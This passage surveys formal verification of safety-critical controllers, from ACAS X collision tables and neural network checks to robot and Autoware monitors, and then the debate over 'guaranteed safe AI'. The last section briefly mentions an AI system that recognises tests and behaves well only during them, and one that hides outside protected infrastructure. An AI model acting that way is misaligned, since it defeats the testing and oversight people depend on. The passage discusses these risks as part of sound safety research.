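In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues took 4,461,600 head-on states from the July 2014 version of the tables. The advice failed the test in 44,306 of them, or about 1% (the paper prints 1.2%). Another advisory would have passed in 32,782 of these failures, but in the other 11,524 the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to pass.

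Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, then checked all 648,591,384,375 points in the next version. They call a state a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the test but another would pass. With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion states, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were not all proved safe, because they include the states in which no advisory passes. The 2016 paper limits this check to about 196 billion states in which no advisory was already in force. It finds about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%, and another 10 to 13 billion states in which no advisory passes.

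One counterexample begins with the intruder 4,000 feet away horizontally and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 25. The pilot is climbing at 33 feet per second. If both continue, the pilot's aircraft will be 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who levels off by decelerating at a quarter of gravity gains only another 68 feet. The intruder, by then 500 feet lower, passes about 32 feet overhead, so following the advice causes a near-collision.

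ACAS X might still correct this advice a few seconds later. It often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it if necessary, so its designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker test, which checks whether an advisory is "safeable", meaning safe already or able to be made safe by a later advisory. Running this test with 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

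The table gives results for two kinds of pilot. The steady pilot hardly changes vertical speed before responding. The erratic pilot may accelerate up or down at half the acceleration of gravity before responding, and may exceed the minimum acceleration by up to a quarter of gravity's when complying.

| Seconds until the pilot follows the first / second advisory | Counterexamples: steady pilot | Counterexamples: erratic pilot | No advisory passes: steady pilot | No advisory passes: erratic pilot |
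|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 266 million | 399 million | 11.0 billion | 11.0 billion |
| 1 / 2 | 100 million | 164 million | 11.3 billion | 11.7 billion |
| 3 / 5 | 39 million | 669 million | 11.5 billion | 12.9 billion |
| 5 / 7 | 32 million | 899 million | 11.6 billion | 14.2 billion |

For the steady pilot, counterexamples become rarer as the delay grows, although a slow pilot is hardly safer than a quick one. According to Jeannin and colleagues, this is because a counterexample requires a better alternative, and a slow pilot has fewer of these. States where no advisory passes become more common instead. The number of counterexamples therefore measures how often the tables miss a provably safe option, not how dangerous the encounters are.

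The remaining counterexamples are more worrying than the first 15 billion. In one, the aircraft is descending and the intruder is 300 feet above it, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The advisory in the table is to maintain the descent, although "Do not descend" would have been safeable. By the time the pilot can follow a second advisory, seven seconds later, it is too late to climb past the intruder, and the steepest descent that ACAS X can request, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to stay clear of it.

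### What a counterexample means

The Markov model weighs each pilot response by its probability, so it can accept advice even when an unlikely response would lead to a near-collision. The hybrid model rejects such advice because it requires every response within its limits to be safe. In one counterexample, the pilot climbs harder for three seconds before obeying "do not climb", which brings the aircraft close to the intruder. Whether this matters depends on how often pilots behave this way, which a proof can't establish.

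The hybrid model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line, while the Markov model allows it to turn, climb or descend. Advice that passes the test may therefore fail against an intruder that manoeuvres. The straight-line assumption can also produce false alarms, since an aircraft descending fast may be more likely to level off than to keep descending.

The designers therefore have to judge whether the advice in each counterexample is a mistake, and in some cases it was. Jeannin and colleagues traced a case much like the "do not climb" example to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X team began to improve that part of the system. The team had also found the "do not climb" problem through simulation. This is evidence that the test detects real defects, but also that ordinary testing can find some of them.

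The comparison covers every point in the tables but not the states between them, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. Suppose that at one point "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 6, and at the next point "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 6. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system would choose "level off", even though it isn't the best advice at either point. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

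Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X: penalizing unproved advice when computing the tables, lowering its score in flight, or replacing it just before it reaches the pilot. The last would amount to a shield. They think it offers the strongest theoretical guarantees, but it would need an additional component.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game, like the one behind the water-tank shield but with continuous motion. For each kind of model, they prove conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision, whatever the intruder does within stated limits. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.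 The paper does not prove that the ACAS X tables recommend a safe manoeuvre when one exists.

### Checking a trained network once

A neural network can store a policy in much less space than a table, but it has no entries to check one by one. Teuber and colleagues instead use the controller monitor as a specification for trained networks and search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output fails the monitor.

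Conditions such as the stopping distance contain squares and products, but fast tools for checking networks can handle only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and use an existing tool to search for violations. Some of these may be artefacts of the approximation, so their software checks each one against the exact formula. This exact check is feasible because each unit in the networks outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Within a small enough region of inputs, such a network is a single linear function, and the check involves only a handful of variables. The method misses no violations and reports no false ones, at least relative to the monitor.

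For Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control networks, the software either completed the proof or listed all the violations in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and the approximation. The aircraft networks were harder to check. These research networks for vertical collision avoidance each have six layers of 45 units, and the advisory in force determines which network is used. The researchers checked eight of them on a laptop processor, for cases where the intruder flies level.

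| Advisory in force | Result | Total run time | Unsafe regions found | Time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 minutes | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 minutes | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 | 2 minutes |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 | 5 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 | 58 minutes |
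| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 | 22 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 | 83 minutes |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 | 32 minutes |

In one unsafe case, the pilot is following a climb advisory when the network reverses it to a descent advisory. A near-collision occurs six seconds later.

The two positive results are narrower than the word "safe" suggests. They rest on the first theorem by Jeannin and colleagues, which assumes that the pilot responds immediately. They leave out "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the networks are correct when they give no alert. Once a network changes the advisory, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six that failed. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found violations in the two "safe" networks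 as well.

As with the ACAS X tables, some of the unsafe regions may contain advice that a later advisory could correct, because the theorem requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But the six-second case shows that at least some of the failures are real.

The check can also reveal failures that average performance hides. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well in tests, but the check showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

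The aircraft networks, with 270 units each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues covers newer tools, including some that list a network's unsafe regions and some that estimate the probability of an unsafe action instead of ruling it out. Network size remains the main obstacle. The only tool in the survey that handles transformers, the architecture behind language models, cannot be applied directly to reinforcement learning policies. Methods that follow a network and its environment through time also rely on approximations that become more conservative with every step they look ahead. Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the reasoning about time to the dL proof, but their method requires an existing proof.

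### Checking afterwards or constraining from the start

Checking a network once removes the need for the controller monitor at run time, but not for the model monitor. Each change to the network's weights requires another check, which could take five hours for one of these aircraft networks.

Checking a policy after training cannot protect a robot while it learns in the real world. This limitation hardly matters for ACAS X, whose designers computed the policy before any aircraft flew with it, or for a network trained in a simulator.

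The check has the greatest advantage over a shield when the policy is bad. Before anyone depends on the network, the check shows the designer specific states where it goes wrong. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the complete list of these states to retrain the network or build a fallback controller. A shield reveals only the unsafe choices the agent happens to make, and it may hide how poor the underlying policy is. But a shield gives protection immediately, while a designer whose network fails the check still needs a safe controller.

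A shield that replaced ACAS X advisories one at a time could cause abrupt switches between "climb" and "descend", which may confuse a pilot under stress. A designer who knows the unsafe regions in advance can instead change the advice that leads into them.

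## Robots and driving software: how often behaviour fits the proved model

One can test a model's accuracy by running the machine with a model monitor and counting how often the monitor rejects the observed behaviour. A single genuine rejection shows that the model is not accurate in Fulton and Platzer's sense. A long run without rejections is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because their definition covers every action the controller allows in every state, and a test covers only the actions that one controller took.

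### From a proof to a robot's processor

Such a count is worth little if the monitor itself contains programming errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that turns a proved dL model into machine code and proves that each translation preserves safety. Their example is a small robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. It is so slow that they treat its speed v as something it can change instantly:

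```
d ≥ 0  ∧  V ≥ 0  ∧  ε ≥ 0   →
[{ { ?(d ≥ εV);  v := ∗;  ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)   ∪   v := 0 };
   t := 0;  { d′ = −v, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
}*]  d ≥ 0
```

The robot is always allowed to stop. It may drive at any speed up to its top speed V if the obstacle is at least εV away, which is the farthest it could travel in the time ε between decisions. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a decision every 0.22 seconds, this distance is 5.5 centimetres.

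ModelPlex supplies the controller monitor. The model monitor is looser than the exact one in Justified Speculative Control. It checks only what the safety proof needs from the new distance d⁺ and clock reading t⁺:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  and  d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The robot must still have enough room to continue at its present speed for the rest of the interval. If it passes this check, the proof can start again from its current state. The exact monitor in the cruise-control case did not guarantee this.

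A drawback of the looser monitor is that it hardly tests the equations of motion. A robot that rolls at twice the commanded speed passes as long as the obstacle is far away. Bohrer and colleagues suggest that an absence of excessive alarms helps validate the model, but with this monitor it mainly shows that the robot stayed far from obstacles.

To allow for rounding, the generated program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity as 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the bounds for d are 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the result of the test d ≥ 5.5 is unknown, and the program stops the robot, as it would if the result were false. Finally, a verified compiler translates the program into code for ARM or x64 processors. Users still have to trust the cores of the theorem provers, the solver for real arithmetic, a hand-written parser and the drivers that read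 the sensor and run the motors.

The researchers ran the code on a physical robot, a GoPiGo3 built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle, and some runs used a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the end. The monitor overrode this controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. The paper plots individual runs and gives no alarm rate, so the test shows that the machine code works on real hardware but does not measure how well the model fits.

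The robot's laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, but the proof assumes correct readings. If the sensor misses an obstacle 10 centimetres away and reports a clear corridor, the model monitor accepts the reading because a larger distance always satisfies its check. The controller monitor then lets the robot drive on.

### A car that follows waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the same tools to a car that steers and accelerates, and this time counted failures. A planner gives the car a series of waypoints. Each has a range of permitted speeds and a curvature k, which is 1 divided by the radius of the arc leading to it, or zero for a straight line. The car has to pass within a distance ε of the waypoint at a permitted speed. The model does not include obstacles. The car will avoid them if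 its route leaves enough clearance to allow for ε, but the planner has to find such a route.

The model describes the waypoint from the driver's seat, x metres ahead and y metres to the left, so the waypoint moves and the car stays put:

x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a

On a straight road k is zero and the waypoint simply approaches at the car's speed. Real cars do not drive perfect arcs, so the model widens each arc into a band. The car is in the band if

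|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

which for a straight road means that the waypoint is less than ε to one side.

The guard on acceleration is a relative of the one at the stop sign, with a speed limit w in place of a standstill. On a straight road, a car that would exceed w may choose acceleration a only if

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − w²)/(2B) + ε ≤ x

where T is the longest time between decisions and B the braking rate. Take the car from the stop-sign example, at 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², and let it speed up at 2 m/s² for half a second. If it must be down to 5 m/s at the waypoint and ε is one metre, it needs 15.85 metres. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres it needs about 19, because the model multiplies the distance to allow for the shorter inside edge of the band.

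KeYmaera X proved that a car that obeys these rules stays in the band and is at a permitted speed whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. A second theorem, on liveness, shows that as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings it there. The proofs took 279 and 589 steps of human guidance, but both theorems hold for every value of ε, T and B, so nobody has to repeat this work for a new car of the same type.

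The tests took place in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more complicated than the model's. One controller steered either hard left or hard right, and three steered in proportion to the error but drove at different speeds. None of these controllers used learning. Amateur human drivers were also tested for comparison. The table shows the average speed and how often the model monitor failed with ε set to one metre.

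| Track | Hard left or right | Proportional, slowest | Proportional, fastest | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 36.8% (4.3 m/s) | 8.2% (6.3 m/s) | 14% (12.6 m/s) | 41.3% (9.9 m/s) |
| Tight turns | 18.6% (3.8 m/s) | 4.0% (4.0 m/s) | 11% (4.7 m/s) | 21.1% (9.7 m/s) |
| Wide, fast curves | did not finish | 66% (29.5 m/s) | 66% (29.5 m/s) | 48% (28.9 m/s) |

The controller monitor failed in fewer than 5% of cases everywhere, so the cars' decisions were nearly always ones the proof permits. The departures from the model were in the resulting motion.

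Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time. That is fair for the two slower tracks, but on the fast one the guarantee did not apply about two-thirds of the time for every automatic controller that finished. It is also unclear what the monitor did on that track. The car is designed to brake when the model monitor fails, but a car that braked hard two-thirds of the time could hardly have averaged 29.5 m/s.

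The human drivers failed 41% of the monitor's checks on the first track but had no accidents, so a mismatch between the driving and the model is a poor predictor of danger. It means only that the proof no longer explains why the car is safe.

The figures for the proportional controllers matter more for reinforcement learning. On the first track, doubling the speed raised the failure rate from 8% to 14%, and on the second, a much smaller increase in speed nearly tripled the rate there. An agent rewarded for arriving quickly would therefore tend to drive fast, which is when its behaviour fits the model worst.

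### Robots beside people

A person near a robot arm is harder to model than a waypoint. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) provide simulated tasks in which a learning robot works with a person, and a shield that they say provably guarantees the person's safety. Their main findings, from agents evaluated on six tasks, are about learning. For instance, an agent given extra reward for imitating an expert could outperform the expert. A simulation cannot measure how often real people move in ways the shield does not account for.

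*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) proves much narrower properties, of a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proofs apply to the program that runs. It compares the person's distance, the robot's speed and the contact force with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels. Each level has its own response: carry on, slow down, stop, or make an emergency stop. The theorems state, among other things, that the robot carries on only when the level is "safe" and that the monitor always picks the mildest response its rules permit.

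These results follow almost directly from the list of responses. They don't cover motion, because the monitor contains no model of how a robot stops or how a person walks. Suppose an arm needs half a second to stop, and somebody walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 80 centimetres in that time, so a stopping threshold of 50 centimetres is too short even if the arm moves no closer. Every theorem still holds with that threshold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the monitor, and tested the monitor on seven written-out situations, without a robot or live sensors.

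### A simulator that contradicts its specification

Learning agents usually train in a simulator, which is also a model. If it differs from the model used in the proof, the agent learns to drive under dynamics that the theorem does not cover. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, encountered this problem in a case study set for the ABZ conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. The organizers supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env.

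The proof covers a single lane and repairs the main weakness of the cruise-control model of 2018, whose leader never changed speed. Here the leader may switch to any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The follower decides at least every T seconds and can count only on its weakest guaranteed braking rate b, even if its brakes are sometimes better. It may choose an acceleration a if it could brake from the next decision onwards and still stop behind the leader, however hard the leader brakes. For a car that will still be moving at the next decision, the gap g between the bumpers has to satisfy

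g > v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(vT + aT²/2) − u²/(2c)

where v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed and c the leader's hardest braking rate. The middle term adds the distance covered before the next decision and the extra stopping distance due to the higher speed.

Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the follower wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. It needs a gap of 14.35 metres, whereas the 2018 model required only 35 centimetres. If the follower can only count on braking at 4 m/s², the gap rises to 25.4 metres. KeYmaera X proved that a follower which obeys this rule never hits the leader, however long the trip. The researchers also proved safety for the reverse case, in which a car approaches from behind and the car in front accelerates to avoid it. This works in the model because all cars have the same top speed.

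When they turned to the simulator, Prebet and colleagues found that it did not match.

| | Specification and proved model | Simulator as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The action "brake" | Slows a moving car | Lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so the car may even speed up |
| Braking strength | Anything between a weakest and a strongest rate | Always the strongest |
| The car in front | May brake hard at any time | Very rarely does |
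| Speed | Between zero and the top speed | Occasionally outside this range |
| Motion | Continuous | In short steps |

In the first row, the agent's "brake" action can make the car accelerate. If a car is moving at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, which is still above the car's speed, so the car speeds up. No theorem about braking applies to such an action. The researchers therefore switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained a new network.

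The simulated motion differed so much from the model that a proper model monitor would have switched off Justified Speculative Control in most situations. The researchers replaced the monitor with a test of whether the current state satisfies the invariant, and had to widen the test's speed limits because the simulated speeds sometimes strayed outside them. The shield then worked, but the software no longer checked whether the cars moved as the proof assumes.

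The network had performed flawlessly in its own simulator. The researchers checked it with the method described in the previous section and found 14,917 sets of situations in which it chose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these situations produced 538 crashes behind an ordinary leader, and the follower could have avoided every one by braking. In a separate test, the leader made an emergency stop while the follower had only its weakest brakes, and the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either a shield that filtered its choices or a monitor that overrode them, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

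A second network was trained under harsher conditions. In each control cycle, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and most episodes began in situations where a crash was avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking leader. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to test miles, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate in such runs is below 0.3%. The check still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes behind an ordinary leader and 8,713 behind a braking one. These counts come from a deliberate search for unsafe situations, so they do not give a crash rate, but they show that the 1,000 runs missed many such situations.

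A few of the crashes were caused by the simulator's arithmetic. In 181 cases with the ordinary leader and 40 with the braking one, the follower crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which is safe according to the theorem. If a simulator updates a car's position ten times a second, using its speed at the start of each step, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 41 metres instead of 40. With a hundred steps a second, it stops after 40.1 metres. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, while nearly all of those caused by the network remained.

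Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as faulty, but they acknowledge that in other cases the model may be wrong. Because their comparison is between two descriptions of a highway, it cannot show which is more accurate. That would require measurements from real traffic.

### Autoware on the streets of a simulated Tokyo

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, by Daisuke Ishii, gives the most detailed measurement of fit. Autoware is open-source driving software used on real vehicles. Ishii studied the part that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. In this set-up, that part consists of two conventional controllers, neither of which learns.

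He simplified the waypoint model from 2019 to a single waypoint and proved its safety and liveness from scratch, because newer versions of KeYmaera X lack some of the commands that the old proofs used. He then changed Autoware to record the car's state, its target waypoint and its commands, and wrote a monitor by hand to compare the records with the model's conditions. The monitor tests whether the car starts in a state the theorem covers, whether it is in the band at each step and whether each acceleration passes the guard. It does not directly test whether the car follows the model's equations between steps.

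The software drove 163 routes on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district, once in a simple simulator that uses textbook equations for a car and once in AWSIM, which has a physics engine. Ishii cut the records into overlapping stretches, each ending when the car reaches or passes the waypoint it was aiming for when the stretch began. This gave roughly 2,700 stretches in the simple simulator and 2,000 in AWSIM. He then repeated the analysis with different tolerances for position and speed.

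| Tolerance: position, speed | Met every condition and reached the target: simple / detailed | Broke a condition and missed the target: simple / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 63.9% / 43.7% | 20.1% / 39.8% |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 70.4% / 66.5% | 17.2% / 19.5% |
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 83.9% / 77.3% | 5.7% / 10.3% |
| 0.8 m, 0.8 m/s | 84.9% / 80.7% | 3.8% / 5.6% |
| 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 84.6% / 77.7% | 1.5% / 4.8% |

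Most of the remaining stretches, between 9% and 13% of the total, began in a state the theorem does not cover. The others reached the target despite breaking a condition on the way.

No stretch in any setting met all the conditions and then missed its target. Ishii takes this as confirmation that the monitor is sound. The result is reassuring about the software, but the geometry allows almost no other result. On a straight road, a car in the band is less than ε to one side of the waypoint, so a car still in the band when it draws level with the waypoint is within ε of it.

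How often the conditions held depends heavily on the tolerance. With a position tolerance of 5 centimetres, the model described fewer than half of the stretches in the detailed simulator. At 20 centimetres it described more than three-quarters. Raising the tolerance to 80 centimetres added only about one percentage point in the simple simulator and three in the detailed one, and it made the theorem's guarantee considerably weaker. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.25-metre lane has about 72 centimetres on each side, so a guarantee to within 20 centimetres keeps it in its lane, while one to within 80 allows it to cross the line. The one-metre tolerance in the AirSim tests would allow it to cross by more than a quarter of a metre.

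A looser model does not always fit better. Widening the speed tolerance from 0.8 to 3.2 m/s let many more stretches reach the target, but hardly increased the share that met every condition, because more of them now reached the target while breaking a condition. At loose settings, Ishii often found violations of the acceleration guard. He considers tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s the best match for what the software achieves.

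One of Ishii's settings is too generous in a different way. Autoware limited its acceleration and braking commands to 1 m/s², but some recorded values were higher, so Ishii set the model's limit to 1.5 m/s². The guard therefore assumes that the car can brake at that rate. From 10 m/s, a car needs 33 metres to stop at 1.5 m/s² and 50 metres at 1 m/s². The guard may allow an acceleration after which the controller, limited to 1 m/s², can no longer slow the car in time. The monitor would detect the problem later, when the car broke a condition, but the car would then have fewer ways to respond.

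The percentages probably overstate how often the software's behaviour fits the model. Seven routes in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one failed without producing any records, and Ishii also left out stretches that ended before the car reached its waypoint. Runs in the detailed simulator tended to fail on curves with a radius under 5 metres, so the analysis is missing some of the hardest driving. All the driving was simulated, and the monitor checked the records afterwards without ever intervening, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run in the car.

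The model's fit would need to be measured separately for a learned controller. Autoware's conventional controllers repeat a narrow range of behaviour, while an agent that explores may try any action the guard permits, including many that were never needed on these 163 routes. The AirSim results suggest that the fit could be considerably worse. There, the same model with the same one-metre tolerance failed 4% to 66% of checks, depending on who was driving and how fast.

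## General-purpose AI: whether the method can extend to an open world

In every case so far, people could say in advance what the danger was and which few quantities it depended on. That is much harder for a general-purpose AI system, which may both write software and give medical advice. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose much the same method for such systems: describe the world, state what must not happen, and prove that it does not happen in the world as described. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia. Seshia had warned in 2017 that it might be impossible even to list the variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

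### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach called "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen after any output of the AI system. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the model. For the car at the stop sign, the three parts are the equations of motion, the condition x ≤ m and the theorem prover.

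The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. This is close to Fulton and Platzer's definition of an accurate model. The guarantee may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide by deliberation how much risk is acceptable. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each plan or program the system produces before anyone uses it.

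They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss a fault and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Each part can be weak or strong. The table shows some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish.

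| World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 2: a standard set of tests |
| 3: probabilistic causal models, fully audited by experts | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
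| 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only from level 8 upwards, where it can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked.

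The levels rank how much safety each option would provide if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Hardly any useful action, for example, could be guaranteed safe in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5, which is generous, because engineers wrote the stop-sign model by hand and nobody derived its braking rate from the laws of physics.

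### Where there are no equations of motion

Andrew Dickson argues against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post from August 2024, mainly because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

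Biology is harder to model than a Mars landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful use of a given DNA sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

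The simulation would also need data on the state of the body at the start. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly says that such proofs would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

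A safety proof doesn't need an exact simulation, though, as the stop-sign model showed. Dalrymple and colleagues also want cautious models. They suggest modelling people by listing possible behaviours without specifying which will occur, so that the verifier has to prove safety for all of them.

But caution helps only if the worst case is tolerable, as it usually is for a car's brakes. An unfamiliar virus could kill a great many people, so a cautious model would rule out every unfamiliar sequence. And if people might do anything with a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer is provably harmless.

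Probabilities are another way to allow for ignorance. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy with a proof of safety for n steps then stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The formula is correct, but using it requires knowing ε, and that limit has to hold in every situation the AI system's choices lead to, including ones nobody has observed.

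Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection by arguing that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This shows at most that accurate models exist. A neural network might predict people's behaviour very well and still be too complicated for anyone to prove anything about it. The argument also doesn't cover systems that do harm because their predictions are wrong.

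Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models, because other people can then challenge the assumptions, but stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model, someone has to define the outcome to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They concede that "harm" has disputed borderline cases and that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A designer could replace harm with something easier to measure, but a substitute that works in normal situations may fail once a capable system optimizes for it. Misinformation is no easier to define because, as Dickson points out, even a genuine photograph can mislead people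 who see it out of context.

The problem already arises when software affects only other software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that controls two motors. Its programmer can prove that it never runs them in opposite directions at the same time. But nobody knows how to specify that a program never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. A proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

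Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This does not rule out verifying a particular system, because designers can choose systems that are easier to check. KeYmaera X proves useful theorems about small models, even though it relies on a procedure whose worst case is harder still.

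Language models can help write specifications, but not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from plain language into formal logic usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. Suppose a model translates "the car stops before the sign" as "the car eventually stops". A car that stops three metres past the sign satisfies the translation, so a proof that the car meets it would give false assurance.

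### Narrower tasks and a change of plan in Britain

Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, answers Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. He aims to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware. An untrusted AI system could design the protection, provided it delivers a proof that a simple, trusted program can check.

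Another commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a more ambitious plan than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating the human body, because the machine only has to compare each order with a list. But the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

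Even a narrow proof must describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a synthesizer matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and they propose components that reveal tampering. Omohundro also concedes that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

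Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also moved towards narrower tasks. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

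The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialized AI systems because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

The agency then dropped its planned second phase, which covered applications to physical systems, and made cybersecurity its priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the physical applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

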